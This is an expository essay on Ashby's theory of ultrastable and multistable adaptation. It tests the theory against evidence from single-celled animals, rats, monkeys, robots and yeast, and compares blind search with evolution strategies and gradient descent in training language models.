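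When an environment does divide, Ashby thought an animal would find the division without any special mechanism, because the quicker process finishes first. He compared this to a chemical reaction that could happen either through thirteen molecules colliding at once or through a series of steps that each need far fewer molecules. The series of steps uses up the ingredients before the single collision makes any progress. Similarly, eight variables, each with an even chance of settling, would take 256 seconds to settle together, but only 32 seconds as two groups of four settling one after the other, so a machine that can settle either way will nearly always settle in groups of four.

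Other environments divide into stages that must come in a certain order. A puppy has to learn to run before it can learn to catch rabbits. In experiments by Wolfe and Cowles, chimpanzees learned to open boxes to obtain tokens only if they had already learned to exchange tokens for fruit. This is the number-plate problem with the digits taken one at a time. To make it work, Ashby assumed that later searching could not break the earlier habit. He cited C. P. Duncan's finding that an electric shock to a rat's brain erased its memory of a maze only if it came within about half an hour of the run. This is evidence that something in a brain becomes fixed with time, whereas nothing in the homeostat does.

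In the 1960 text reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Multistable System*, Ashby explicitly assumes that the environment consists of many weakly interacting subsystems with many states of equilibrium. The animal's reacting part is also divided, and each subsystem has its own essential variables and its own feedback to its step-mechanisms. In the same edition's chapter *Adaptation in the multistable system*, Ashby mentions an environment whose parts affect one another almost as much as possible, but says this case "can be dismissed briefly". In 1952 he had already said that, as far as anyone then knew, extremely complex environments "go beyond any possibility of being adapted to".

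This is a reasonable restriction on a theory of animals, because animals also fail when too many things depend on one another. Ashby pointed out that intelligence tests become harder in the same way. But the restriction means that the multistable system avoids the homeostat's problem rather than solving it. When too many parts of the environment depend on one another, the search still takes as long as before.

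The assumption that each subsystem has its own essential variables is harder to defend. If one habit leads an animal to the wrong place and another leaves it hungry there, the animal can't tell from its hunger which habit to change. Ashby's rule in 1952 was to change "the step-functions responsible", and in a multistable system these are the ones in the subsystem whose variables reached critical states. That subsystem may have had good settings, with the fault elsewhere. It may still find new settings that compensate, as the ring of three units did when the operator reversed a connection that no uniselector controlled. But each repair requires another search and may disturb other subsystems.

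Ashby illustrates such a conflict with a kitten that has learned to go right up to its mother when cold and to red meat when hungry. If it is cold and hungry and sees a fire, it may go right up to the fire. The burn then changes the step-functions, and the kitten tries other combinations until one is safe.

Ashby admitted in 1952 that he had no rigorous proof that a brain of 10 billion neurons could sort out all its conflicts in this way, and that the mathematics had hardly begun. He relied instead on a comparison with natural selection, which had co-ordinated the spinal reflexes and the body's chemistry by removing what failed and trying random replacements. He suggested that an adult's skills rest on a comparable number of trials. For example, before someone can put the cap on a fountain pen without damaging the nib, he has put buttons through buttonholes, keys into keyholes and corks into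 bottles thousands of times.

Repetition on this scale is not enough by itself. At one trial a second, twenty years allow about 630 million trials, or a little over 2^29. If each variable had an even chance of being right on each trial, a search that had to get them all right at once could settle about 29 variables in that time. In four billion years it could settle fewer than 60. Nearly all the reduction in search time therefore has to come from dividing the system into parts. Natural selection also has an advantage over a single brain because it works on populations, so a harmful mutation in one animal leaves the others' genes intact.

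Ashby gave a different argument that brains must be at least roughly multistable. He reasoned that a nervous system can learn one thing without losing another, although it is not permanently divided into separate parts. Some of its variables must therefore stay constant while others change, and each step-function must have only local effects. To conclude that such variables are common throughout the brain, he had to assume that the ones involved in any particular habit are typical. He was apparently not satisfied with the argument, since a summary in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1956) mentions a "better proof" than the one in his book.

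### DAMS and later simulations

Ashby also tried to build a multistable machine, which he called DAMS, for "dispersive and multistable system". "Dispersive" means that different stimuli activate different sets of part-functions. Unlike the homeostat, DAMS never became a standard demonstration. The index to Ashby's journal, published online by The Estate of W. Ross Ashby, has separate headings for DAMS and DAMS II, and in one entry he asks how to invent a game for DAMS II that would "let it show what it is good at". Evidently he had not yet found a test that showed the new machine's abilities as clearly as reversing a connection had shown the homeostat's.

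The simulations by Capehart, Battle and Williams support Ashby's explanation of the failure more than his proposed solution. Searches went better with fewer units, fewer connections, or units that could operate largely independently of their neighbours, but none of the simulations tested whether a large system would divide itself into suitable parts and then co-ordinate them.

A model of muscular control comes closer to that question. In *Neural Control of Redundant (Abundant) Systems as Algorithms Stabilizing Subspaces*, Akulin, Carlier and colleagues (2015) asked how a person who slips can regain balance with a different pattern of movements each time. In their model, many variables, such as the forces exerted by different muscles, must together satisfy a smaller number of conditions, *M*. When feedback connections were chosen at random, the proportion of stable systems was about 2^−*M*,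 or roughly one in a thousand for ten conditions. Ashby's 1952 calculation similarly halved the chance of stability for each extra variable.

Akulin and colleagues then let the system change its own feedback using a rule they called "act on the most nimble", which alters the role of the most unstable variable first. Like the homeostat's relay, the rule mostly uses information about the variable it changes. It raised the chance of success considerably, though it is much simpler than a gradient method, which uses the error to work out which way to adjust every connection.

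The chance rose further when they arranged the variables in "generations", each much slower than the one before, and allowed later generations to inhibit the activity of earlier ones. If the speeds could be tuned freely, a system of any size could always find a stable solution. This resembles Ashby's idea of settling in succession, with differences in speed separating the stages. However, the fastest and slowest generations may have to differ in speed by many orders of magnitude.

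## Do animals, cells or robots adapt this way?

A brain needs to be divided up in the way Ashby proposed only if it is ultrastable. In the 1952 edition, he used examples of animal behaviour to argue that brains are ultrastable, but admitted that other theories might fit the same facts equally well. He therefore offered a proof that "the organism must be ultrastable".

### The argument from necessity

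The proof starts from two assumptions: that an animal and its surroundings are state-determined when taken together, and that the animal's behaviour can follow one regular pattern for a while and then switch to a different one. Ashby thought few scientists would doubt either assumption. Whatever changed between two regular periods must have stayed constant during each of them, so it was a step-function, as in his example of the frog's heart. He rejected chance events at the atomic scale as an alternative explanation, because they might explain the change but not the regularity before and after it. He then had to add only that the organism has more than a few step-functions for it to count as ultrastable.

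Regular behaviour is weaker evidence of a constant cause than it seems. In the two-unit example, suppose the operator's connection is −2 and the other connection drifts slowly from 0.4 down to −0.6. An observer who records only whether the magnets return after a push will see them return every time until the drifting connection passes −½, and run away every time after that. The behaviour changes abruptly even though the connection changes gradually. Timing the magnets' return would reveal the drift, but Ashby's pharmacologist recorded only whether the heart slowed or quickened.

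The proof also doesn't show how the new value came about. Ashby described how a hormone can switch a mammal to a different pattern of behaviour, and the animal does not search for anything in that case. An observer would see the same two regular patterns whether an animal worked out the correct setting or reached it by chance at the tenth attempt. To get from step-functions to a blind search, Ashby assumed, rather than proved, that the organism adapts by trial and error, with no trial any better than the last.

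The homeostat changes its settings when a variable crosses a boundary. The new settings have no relation to what went wrong, and the machine keeps the first ones that work. An animal could have any one of these three features without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

### A single-celled animal

Ashby's first example was Jennings's description of *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal that lives attached to debris. Jennings directed fine grains of carmine, a red dye, at the animal's mouth. At first it went on feeding. Then it bent to one side, and if the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that drive water towards its mouth. If that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it skipped the earlier responses and contracted at once. After ten or fifteen minutes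 of this, it detached itself and swam away to make a new tube elsewhere.

Ashby thought this closely resembled an ultrastable system, provided that *Stentor* contains step-functions and meets their critical states before its essential variables reach their extreme limits. This condition also answers Di Paolo's question of how a variable can be essential if it can go out of bounds without killing the animal. The boundary that triggers the search has to lie some distance inside the boundary of survival, so that crossing it gives early warning.

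Jennings's results later lost credibility. Reynierse and Walsh could not reproduce them in 1967, but they had used a different species of *Stentor*, which prefers to swim freely and did so whenever they gave it carmine. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, returned to the species Jennings had studied. Carmine rarely affected their cells, so they instead used pulses of polystyrene beads in a solution of sodium azide, a toxic preservative.

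Few of the animals went through the whole sequence, but the responses tended to come in Jennings's order. All 44 animals that detached had contracted first. Bending or a change in the cilia came before the first contraction in 40 of the 44 cases that included both.

This order is evidence against a blind search. The homeostat's uniselectors also step in a fixed order, but their values are random, so later positions are no more drastic than earlier ones. *Stentor* begins with responses that disrupt it little and leaves its home only at the end. Dexter and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy may have evolved because it spares the animal a disruptive move away from a good hunting ground.

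The choice between contracting again and leaving does seem to be random. The share of animals still attached after *k* contractions fell roughly as e^(−0.689*k*), so the chance of detaching after any one contraction was

1 − e^(−0.689) ≈ 0.50.

The data are consistent with the animal having a 50% chance of detaching after each contraction, regardless of how many times it has contracted before. One animal in eight would then still be attached after three contractions. But this is a random choice between two responses the animal already has, and doesn't produce a new way of behaving.

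The experiment reveals less about the other two features. The beads clearly triggered the responses, but Dexter and colleagues could not tell whether the animals were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its duration or a build-up of azide, so any boundary is still unknown. It is also unclear whether a detached animal has kept a successful setting, because swimming away removes the irritation whether or not anything in the animal has changed. The researchers followed a few animals after they detached, but did not stimulate them again.

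### A rat on an electrified floor

Ashby's second example came from the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat in a box with a metal grill for a floor. When Mowrer electrified the grill, the rat jumped, ran, squealed, bit the grill and thrashed about. Sooner or later it pressed a pedal that stopped the shocks. After the tenth trial, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began.

In Ashby's explanation, the shock strongly excites the rat's brain, and step-functions there keep changing while the excitation lasts. They stop changing when the connections between skin and muscle make the rat press the pedal in response to a shock. The circuit is then stable, because when the voltage on the grill rises, the rat presses the pedal and removes it. The rat's brain has adapted to the pedal, although the pedal has no direct connection to the part of the brain that changed.

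The rat plausibly has a boundary that triggers change and keeps a setting that works, but the ten trials are hard to explain, because a rat built like the homeostat should need only one success. Ashby could reply that the rat may have hit the pedal by luck under a poor setting, just as one line in a bad field may happen to lead to rest. The next shock would then start a new search. If so, each rat should switch suddenly from fumbling to going straight to the pedal, at a trial that differs from rat to rat.

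Averaging results across many animals can hide sudden jumps in individual performance. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual records from several kinds of conditioning experiment and found that most animals improved abruptly, even where the group average rose smoothly. This supports Ashby's step-functions, but an abrupt change could follow either a blind search or a gradual accumulation of evidence that passes a threshold.

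The rat's early movements are not random in the way that uniselector positions are. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that a threatened animal falls back on a few defensive reactions typical of its species, such as fleeing or freezing. He used this to explain why rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by running away but often struggle to learn to avoid it by pressing a lever. His argument was mainly about shocks that the animal can prevent by responding to a warning signal, whereas Mowrer's rat was escaping a shock that had already begun. Even so, evolution seems to have narrowed the range of things a frightened rat will try.

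### Crossed muscles and nerves

An animal that can stabilise any arrangement of its body and surroundings should recover when a surgeon reverses part of its body. Ashby cited two experiments on monkeys. Marina swapped the attachments of the muscles that turn an eyeball inwards and outwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them crosswise. After the nerves regrew, the monkey's movements were very badly co-ordinated, but they improved until it could move about almost normally.

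These operations resemble reversing a commutator on the homeostat, and the outcome is similar, but the outcome alone does not show how the animal reached it. Marina's result, as Ashby reports it, includes no period in which the eyes moved wrongly and went through other arrangements, although a search could have taken place while the wound was healing. Sperry's monkey did go through a period of poor movement, but it then improved gradually, which the homeostat cannot do.

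Sperry's other experiments in the 1940s are much less favourable to Ashby. When he swapped the muscles that raise and lower a rat's foot, the rat moved the foot the wrong way and did not learn to correct it. Frogs whose eyes he had turned upside down struck downwards at food above them and upwards at food below them, and they also kept making the same mistake. A frog that misses its food soon has an essential variable outside its limits, so Ashby's trigger for a search was present. The connections that needed to change evidently could not, at least not in response to failure.

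Ashby's proof does not apply to these cases, so they do not refute it. Ashby assumed an organism that changes from one regular way of behaving to another, and the frogs had only one. His conclusion that the organism must be ultrastable therefore applies only to those organisms, and those parts of their nervous systems, that can adapt by trial and error.

### Neurons that regulate their own activity

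Ashby had to assume that nervous systems contain suitable step-functions, and Di Paolo remarked in 2006 that the actual mechanisms in real organisms "remain to be specified". One candidate is *homeostatic plasticity*, a group of processes by which a neuron keeps its long-term activity roughly constant. In one of several that Williams reviews, the level of calcium inside a neuron falls when the neuron fires too little. The drop increases the currents that excite the neuron and reduces those that inhibit it, so it fires more easily. Too much firing has the opposite effect.

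Another of these processes, synaptic scaling, changes the strengths of the connections that a neuron receives. In cultured cells from the cortex, a high firing rate weakens all the excitatory connections to a neuron and a low rate strengthens them, over hours or days. The scaling is multiplicative, so if two connections have strengths of 4 and 2, halving both leaves the first still twice as strong as the second. The neuron can therefore reduce its overall activity while keeping the relative strengths that earlier learning produced.

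Homeostatic plasticity in neurons has a second loop like the homeostat's, in which a variable that strays too far changes the parameters that govern it. But the neuron changes these parameters in the direction that corrects the error, rather than at random, so it does not have to try settings and discard them. This makes it more like a thermostat that regulates its own sensitivity than like a uniselector.

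Williams built similar rules into simulated networks of a kind often used to control robots, in which neurons act on one another continuously through loops. A neuron in such a network can become *saturated*, meaning that its output stays near its maximum or minimum whatever its input, so it blocks any signal passing through it. Rules that scaled a neuron's inputs or shifted its threshold improved the passage of signals. This result is useful, but it concerns the condition of the network rather than the success of the animal or robot that contains it, since a neuron can fire at a normal rate while the animal or robot does something that harms it.

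### Robots with inverted vision

Neuronal regulation would help an animal adapt if the animal's failures in the outside world reliably disturbed its neurons. Di Paolo tried to produce this link by artificial evolution in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). He was following the psychologist J. G. Taylor, who had used Ashby's theory to explain how people get used to glasses that distort their vision.

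Di Paolo's simulated robot had a round body, two light sensors set well apart and a small neural network. He bred successive generations of controllers and rewarded those that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons' activity within set bounds. A connection changed only when the activity of a neuron left those bounds. Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, followed his method closely and give the simplest of the rules for changing a connection as

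Δ*w* = *δηp* *z*₁*z*₂.

Here *w* is the strength of the connection, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the outputs of the neurons it joins. Evolution sets the rate *η*, and the factor *δ* keeps *w* between −8 and 8. The factor *p* is zero while the receiving neuron's activation, corrected for its bias, lies between −2 and 2, and is positive or negative outside this range.

After evolving the robots, Di Paolo swapped their left and right sensors. The robots could no longer find the light, and in most cases this pushed neurons out of bounds, which triggered changes in their connections. According to Williams, about half of the robots that had been stable over long runs eventually recovered, although Di Paolo had never rewarded them for coping with inverted vision. Robots also recovered from large changes in the strength of their sensors or motors.

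Like the homeostat, the robot changes its connections when activity goes out of bounds and keeps them once it returns. But the equation sets the size and sign of each change from the current activity, whereas the homeostat's changes are random. Recovery times reflect this difference. Robots took longer to recover when Di Paolo swapped their sensors later in their lives. The length of the homeostat's search does not depend on how long the machine has been settled.

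Williams doubted how much the recovery proves. A robot with a single sensor can reach a light by moving towards it in loops, as the recovered robots did. Balaam rebuilt the experiment and found that fewer than half of the robots recovered. He also tested networks of the same size with random settings, and almost 10 per cent approached the light. If one setting in ten works, even a random search needs only ten trials on average, so the task may be too easy to show what the evolved link contributes. Williams added that Di Paolo's rules are unlike real homeostatic plasticity. Di Paolo's rules strengthen or weaken single connections according to joint activity, which tends to cause runaway activity, and neuroscientists think that homeostatic plasticity exists partly to prevent this.

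Santos and colleagues inverted their agent's vision repeatedly, swapping its sensors every 250 seconds over a lifetime of 15,000 seconds. The agent had only three neurons. During evolution, they rewarded agents for doing well with normal vision throughout life, and for doing badly with inverted vision in the first half of life and well in the second. At first, the best agent kept turning whenever its vision was inverted. After about 10,000 seconds, it approached the light with both normal and inverted vision, and its neurons stayed within bounds in both cases.

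This repeats the result of Ashby's trial with alternating environments. The agent no longer had to go out of bounds each time its sensors changed over. It still moved successfully with normal vision, but its neural activity while doing so had changed as a side effect. Williams calls the loss of the earlier arrangement in such cases "organisation death", because the system survives but not in its previous form. The experiment is weaker evidence for ultrastability than Di Paolo's, because Santos and colleagues had selected the agent for adapting to exactly this disturbance.

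### Cells with a problem they have never met

Biologists have argued that Ashby's theory applies to much simpler organisms. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* treats fungi as ultrastable and cites, among other evidence, their regrowth towards food they have met before. This regrowth shows that fungi retain something from past experience, but not that failure triggers a search, and growing towards a known food source is close to the opposite of a random trial.

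Swimming bacteria come closer to Ashby's idea. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a largely random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it stays longer on good headings than on bad ones. But the bacterium responds to whether conditions have worsened over the last few seconds, not to a fixed limit, and it soon loses even a good heading.

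The most direct test of random adaptation gives cells a problem that evolution has not prepared them for. Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, did this with baker's yeast. They put URA3, a gene that yeast needs to grow without the nutrient uracil, under the control of artificial DNA. They had removed every sequence from this DNA that the cell's known regulators could recognise, so the cell had no ready-made way to turn the gene up. They then took away the uracil and added a drug that blocks the gene's product, so each cell needed more of that product.

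Most of the cells stopped growing and never resumed. About one in 1,000 eventually founded a colony, some after days and others after weeks. With other control sequences, the proportion ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000. The cells that recovered had increased the expression of the gene they needed, and their descendants inherited the change. In some strains, the same control sequence also controlled a second gene that the cell did not need. Expression of the needed gene rose relative to that of the second gene, so the change happened at least partly at the gene itself and was not a general response to starvation.

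To rule out mutation, Freddolino and colleagues sequenced eight recovered populations and found only one with a nearby mutation common enough to explain its growth. Recovered cells also gradually lost the ability to grow quickly without uracil after growing with it again, whereas a mutation should have lasted. The homeostat, by contrast, changes a setting only when that setting proves unstable.

The proposed explanation is a search in which each gene responds to the health of the whole cell:

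Δ*Eₜ* = *k* sgn(Δ*Fₜ* Δ*Eₜ*₋₁) + *η*.

*E* is the gene's activity, *F* is the cell's health, *k* is the size of a step, and *η* is random noise. The function sgn is 1 if the quantity in brackets is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the gene's activity has just risen and the cell's health has improved, the product is positive and the activity tends to rise again. If activity has risen and health has declined, activity tends to fall. For example, if *k* is 0.1 and the noise is 0.1 or −0.1, the next change is 0 or −0.2.

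This search is only partly blind, because each gene retains a record of the direction of its last change. No boundary starts or stops the search either, since any change in health affects the next step. A threshold appears only when the drug is strong. Until the gene's activity is high enough to overcome the drug, changing it doesn't affect the cell's health, and in the simulation it wanders at random. Above that level, improvements in health guide it upwards. With little of the drug, the simulated gene's activity rose almost directly, and real cells turned the gene up within a few hours.

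A large system can adapt much more easily when it can detect partial success. In another simulation, 1,000 genes with random starting values all moved close to their best levels, although the only feedback they received was whether the cell as a whole was getting better or worse. Ashby's 1,000 variables had almost no chance of succeeding together, because his test only distinguished success from failure. The simulation's measure of health rose whenever the genes as a group moved closer to their best levels, and real cells may not have such a smooth guide.

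The experiments are better evidence for random adaptation than for this equation. Deleting one gene that affects the packaging of DNA almost eliminated recovery, and deleting another made it more than ten times as common, but the molecular details remain unknown. Freddolino and colleagues also found that URA3 activity kept rising in lineages that had been dividing for longer, as their rule predicts. But part of that rise could have a simpler cause, since cells with more of the protein were more likely to divide and their descendants inherited its level.

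This points to a rival explanation, described in *Global coordination in adaptation to gene rewiring* (2015). Genetically identical cells differ by chance in the activity of their genes, and a new environment may favour the few that happen to be in a suitable state, so no cell has to search. The cells would be like a thousand homeostats with their relays disconnected and their uniselectors in different positions, of which only the stable ones survive. Freddolino and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by selecting the cells with the highest URA3 activity before starvation. These cells did not form colonies at a substantially higher rate than the rest.

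Earlier experiments with another yeast gene, HIS3, gave a different pattern. Researchers put the gene, which yeast needs to make the nutrient histidine, under the control of the system for digesting galactose, then moved the cells to glucose, which shuts that system down. According to *Collective Dynamics of Gene Expression in Cell Populations* (2011), the population adapted within about 10 generations and stayed adapted for hundreds more, and selection was not the cause. *Cellular Plasticity Enables Adaptation to Unforeseen Cell-Cycle Rewiring Challenges* (2012) reports similar results when the gene was under the control of the system that times cell division, and infers that cells have a general, non-specific search mechanism. It also notes that mutations may have played a part. A state that lasts for hundreds of generations meets Ashby's requirement that what works is kept, but a mutation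 would also produce such a state.

*A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges* (2025) presents a more recent model that reproduces the course of several such experiments. In one, bacteria had to live on biphenyl, a toxic source of carbon, while the experimenters diluted the culture a hundredfold every day. The population shrank steeply for about five days before it escaped extinction. Researchers cannot tell from the population's size over time whether each surviving cell searched for a better state or had started in one. To find out, they would need to follow single cells from before the challenge until they recover or die.

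## How far does the process resemble training?

Ashby compared his idea with natural selection two years before Wiener did. In the preface to the 1952 edition, he described the book as developing, in a sense, a theory of the "natural selection" of behaviour patterns. Just as successful forms tend to replace unsuccessful ones in a species because the dead cannot breed, stable patterns tend to replace unstable ones in a nervous system because the unstable ones tend to destroy themselves.

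The homeostat's process seems to resemble the training of an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, determine what the network does. A training program, rather than a person setting each weight, changes the weights until the network does well on some measure, much as the homeostat changes its connections until its magnets settle.

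Ashby's analogy leaves out heredity. Offspring resemble their parents, so natural selection can build on a small improvement. The preface promises "ever better adaptation", but the homeostat's trials do not build on one another.

### Can a machine outplay its designer?

If selection can produce settings that nobody chose, it might also produce abilities that the designer lacks. Ashby argued for this in his 1952 article "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" Asaro's bibliography also lists a talk on the mechanical chess-player at that year's Macy conference. In the talk, Ashby set aside machines that win by looking more moves ahead and asked whether a machine could develop a deeper strategy than its designer could give it.

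The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, connects the article with the argument from design for the existence of God. That argument assumes that a thing cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby replied that a machine can, if its designer lets it use information from its own experience. The machine's full designer is then its builder and the environment that supplied the information.

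Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956) sets out the mechanism, starting from the claim that answers are easy to produce. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, about 73 binary digits can specify it. By Ashby's calculation, the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this code more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child may also write the equation, but will just as readily write that the sum equals 2. Learning some mathematics makes the child "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false versions.

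Second, a person can choose a selector instead of choosing the answer. A gardener, for example, can choose a sieve and let it separate out the stones. Ashby measured selection in bits. If he knows only two plumbers and chooses to call Green, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

The plumber example makes amplification look easier than it is, because somebody had already matched the directory's names to its numbers. A machine facing a new problem has no directory. In Ashby's design, it gets the missing information from trials, as the homeostat does. The selector lets random variation disturb the system until a chosen condition holds, then blocks the variation. The designer supplied the homeostat's variation as a table of random numbers. A critic might object to this, but Ashby answered that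 a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table.

The designer still has to supply the condition, a reliable signal of whether it holds, and a way of keeping whatever meets it. Ashby imagined applying the method to a whole economy, with the conditions that fewer than 100,000 people are unemployed, violent crimes number fewer than ten a week, and every family has more than £500 a year. The machine would accept any society that met these conditions. If its crime figures came from police records, a government could appear to meet the crime condition by no longer recording assaults. Selection can meet a condition in ways the designer did not know, but it cannot correct a badly chosen condition or a false signal.

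Chess suits the argument because a designer who plays badly can still tell who has won. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing chess programs. This supports Ashby's conclusion, although AlphaZero also looked many moves ahead, which he had wanted to exclude. AlphaZero used its results to calculate how to adjust its weights, so its success does not support blind trial and error as the method.

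### The cost of a pass-or-fail signal

A blind search can in principle select as much as anyone wants, but the cost rises steeply. If a setting has a chance *p* of passing, then keeping one that passes selects

log₂(1/*p*) bits

and takes 1/*p* trials on average. A one-in-1,000 chance means about 10 bits and 1,000 trials. Each further bit doubles the number of trials, so 20 bits take about a million.

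The amount of selection depends on the fraction of settings that are stable, not on the number available. Ashby wrote in 1956 that he had given the homeostat about 300,000 random combinations. Choosing one particular combination from 300,000 would take about 18 bits. But if a quarter of them are stable, the machine selects only two bits, and chance determines which stable combination it ends with. In the earlier two-unit example, where three-quarters of the values pass, a search selects about 0.4 bits.

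The search is slow because trials nearly always fail, and an expected failure provides very little information. If a trial has one chance in 1,000 of success, it yields about 0.011 bits on average. Ashby pointed out that the most efficient questions have equally likely answers, because each halves the remaining possibilities. Ten such questions would identify one setting out of 1,024. The homeostat cannot narrow the search this way, since it can only put one complete setting into effect and wait for the result.

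Ashby also saw that a search can go much faster when small changes have small effects. An aircraft designer can often go straight to the best shape, because strength and lightness vary continuously with the measurements. Chess is harder because moving a rook by one square may abruptly change the value of a position. Ashby thought evolution would have been far slower if such continuity were not common in nature. The most widely used method of training neural networks depends on the same property.

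### Four ways of changing the settings

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a machine has three settings, each between −1 and 1, and each must come within 0.1 of a hidden target. If every target is at least 0.1 from either end of the range, a random value has a 1 in 10 chance of being close enough, so the chance that three random values are all close enough is 1 in 1,000.

The homeostat draws one set, tests it, and draws another if it fails. This takes 1,000 draws on average. The search ends at the first set that passes, even if it only just passes. A near miss is no more useful to the search than a wide one.

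*Random search* with a score draws many sets of values, measures how close each comes to the target, and keeps the best. Out of 5,000 sets, about five would pass the homeostat's test, and random search would keep the closest of them. It does not use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones.

*Evolution strategies* start from a current setting and try small random changes to it. Instead of adopting the best changed copy, they add up all the changes, weighting each according to how well its copy did:

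*w* ← *w* + (α/*N*) Σ *Zᵢεᵢ*.

Here *w* is the current setting, *N* is the number of copies, and α controls the size of the step. *εᵢ* is the random change in copy *i* before scaling, and *Zᵢ* is that copy's score relative to the average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a single setting is 0.34, its target is 0.3, and the method tries 0.44 and 0.24. The second trial is closer to the target, so the upward change gets a weight of −1 and the downward change a weight of 1. With α = 0.02, the setting moves to 0.32, which is an improvement even though both trials were further from the target than 0.34.

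*Gradient descent* calculates how steeply the error changes with each setting, then moves every setting slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is the squared distance from the target *t*, the slope for a setting *w* is 2(*w* − *t*). Subtracting a tenth of the slope removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Three settings that each start 0.6 from their targets all come within 0.1 after nine steps. Thirty settings would also take nine steps, whereas drawing all thirty at random until they were all that close at once would take 10^30 trials on average.

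| Method | What changes | Feedback | What it keeps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | The positions of the uniselectors | Pass or fail | The first combination that passes | When every magnet is within its limit; it starts again if one goes out |
| Random search | All the weights, in many separate copies | One score for each copy | The best copy or copies | After a set number of copies |
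| Evolution strategies | All the weights, in slightly altered copies | One score for each copy | A weighted sum of the changes | After a set number of rounds, or when progress ends |
| Gradient descent | All the weights of one network | A slope for each weight | The adjusted weights, as the start of the next step | After a set number of steps, or when progress ends |

One advantage of the homeostat over gradient descent is that it needs no knowledge of how its settings produce their effects. To calculate slopes, a training program has to trace how each weight affects the final error. Nobody could have done this in advance for the glass fibre that Ashby used to join two magnets, but the homeostat adapted to it. Random search and evolution strategies share this advantage because they need only a score.

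The methods also treat small errors differently. Gradient descent normally changes the weights in response to any error with a nonzero gradient, while the homeostat doesn't change its connections until a magnet reaches 45 degrees. Li argues that this threshold protects good settings, which the machine would keep leaving if the uniselector moved in proportion to every deviation. But a high threshold also makes learning cruder.

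### Tuning large models by random changes

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that blind search can work even on a language model with billions of weights, if the model has already had most of its training. They added random noise to all the weights of a trained model, up to 5,000 times, and scored each altered copy on a small set of problems. They kept the best 50 copies and let them vote on the answers to new problems. This method mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training on models of up to 8 billion weights.

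The result fits Ashby's formula, in which the number of trials depends on the proportion of settings that pass and not directly on the number of settings. Gan and Isola found that this proportion rises with model size. Their method's accuracy stayed near zero for untrained networks of every size they tried, and the method also failed on GPT-2, a small early model. Where the method worked, gradient descent had already brought the weights to a region where useful changes were common, while the homeostat starts without such preparation.

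A copy could score better, and so count as "useful", just by presenting its answers in the right format. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model reached 86.7 per cent accuracy. Gan and Isola attributed 19 percentage points of this to answers that the original model had got right but put in the wrong format, and 12.3 points to problems that it had got wrong. The criterion counted both kinds of correction equally.

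Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and altered only the model's final scores for the possible next pieces of text. Each "copy" had its own random adjustments, which favoured some pieces over others and stayed the same for every problem. They then selected and voted as before. On one mathematics test, this raised a model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent when they altered all the weights.

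Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that nearby weights may still contain specialists, but the gains do not require them. On strong models, voting among ordinary random answers gave much of the same benefit without selecting copies. Selection mattered more on weaker models, where it removed unreliable voters. These results are only partly evidence for a search like Ashby's, because the homeostat uses one setting at a time and cannot combine several by voting. Gan and Isola's method did substantially worse when they kept only the best copy.

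Evolution strategies have produced large gains in a single model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned all the weights of several language models using only 30 altered copies in each round. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. The task was to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The accuracy of one model with 3 billion weights rose from 10 to 60.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful answers and usually adjusts its weights by gradient descent, reached 32.5 per cent at best.

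*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method can work without finding good copies to move towards, although this had seemed unlikely with so few copies. The study compared each round's 30 copies with the parent model that produced them. At the start of training, many copies were better than the parent. Later, for long periods, every copy was worse, yet the parent continued to improve, as in the example with 0.44 and 0.24.

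To find out why, Dailey and colleagues tried the same random directions at different distances from the parent. Directions that did relatively well at a large distance also tended to do relatively well close by, where some of them improved on the parent. Using smaller changes from the beginning produced more copies that beat the parent, but training made less progress because noise obscured the differences between the copies. They also tried following only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but less than it did with the weighted sum.

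The weighted sum is still a very rough guide. In a simplified version of their analysis, the movement at right angles to the gradient is larger than the movement along it by a factor of

√((*d* − 1)/*N*),

where *d* is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the factor is about 15,000. The update can help only because most of that sideways movement does little harm.

This finding shows a clear difference between evolution strategies and the homeostat. A machine that kept only copies better than the current one would have kept none during those periods and would have stopped improving. Evolution strategies can improve even when every copy is worse than the current one, because they compare how much worse each copy is and use the result in the next round.

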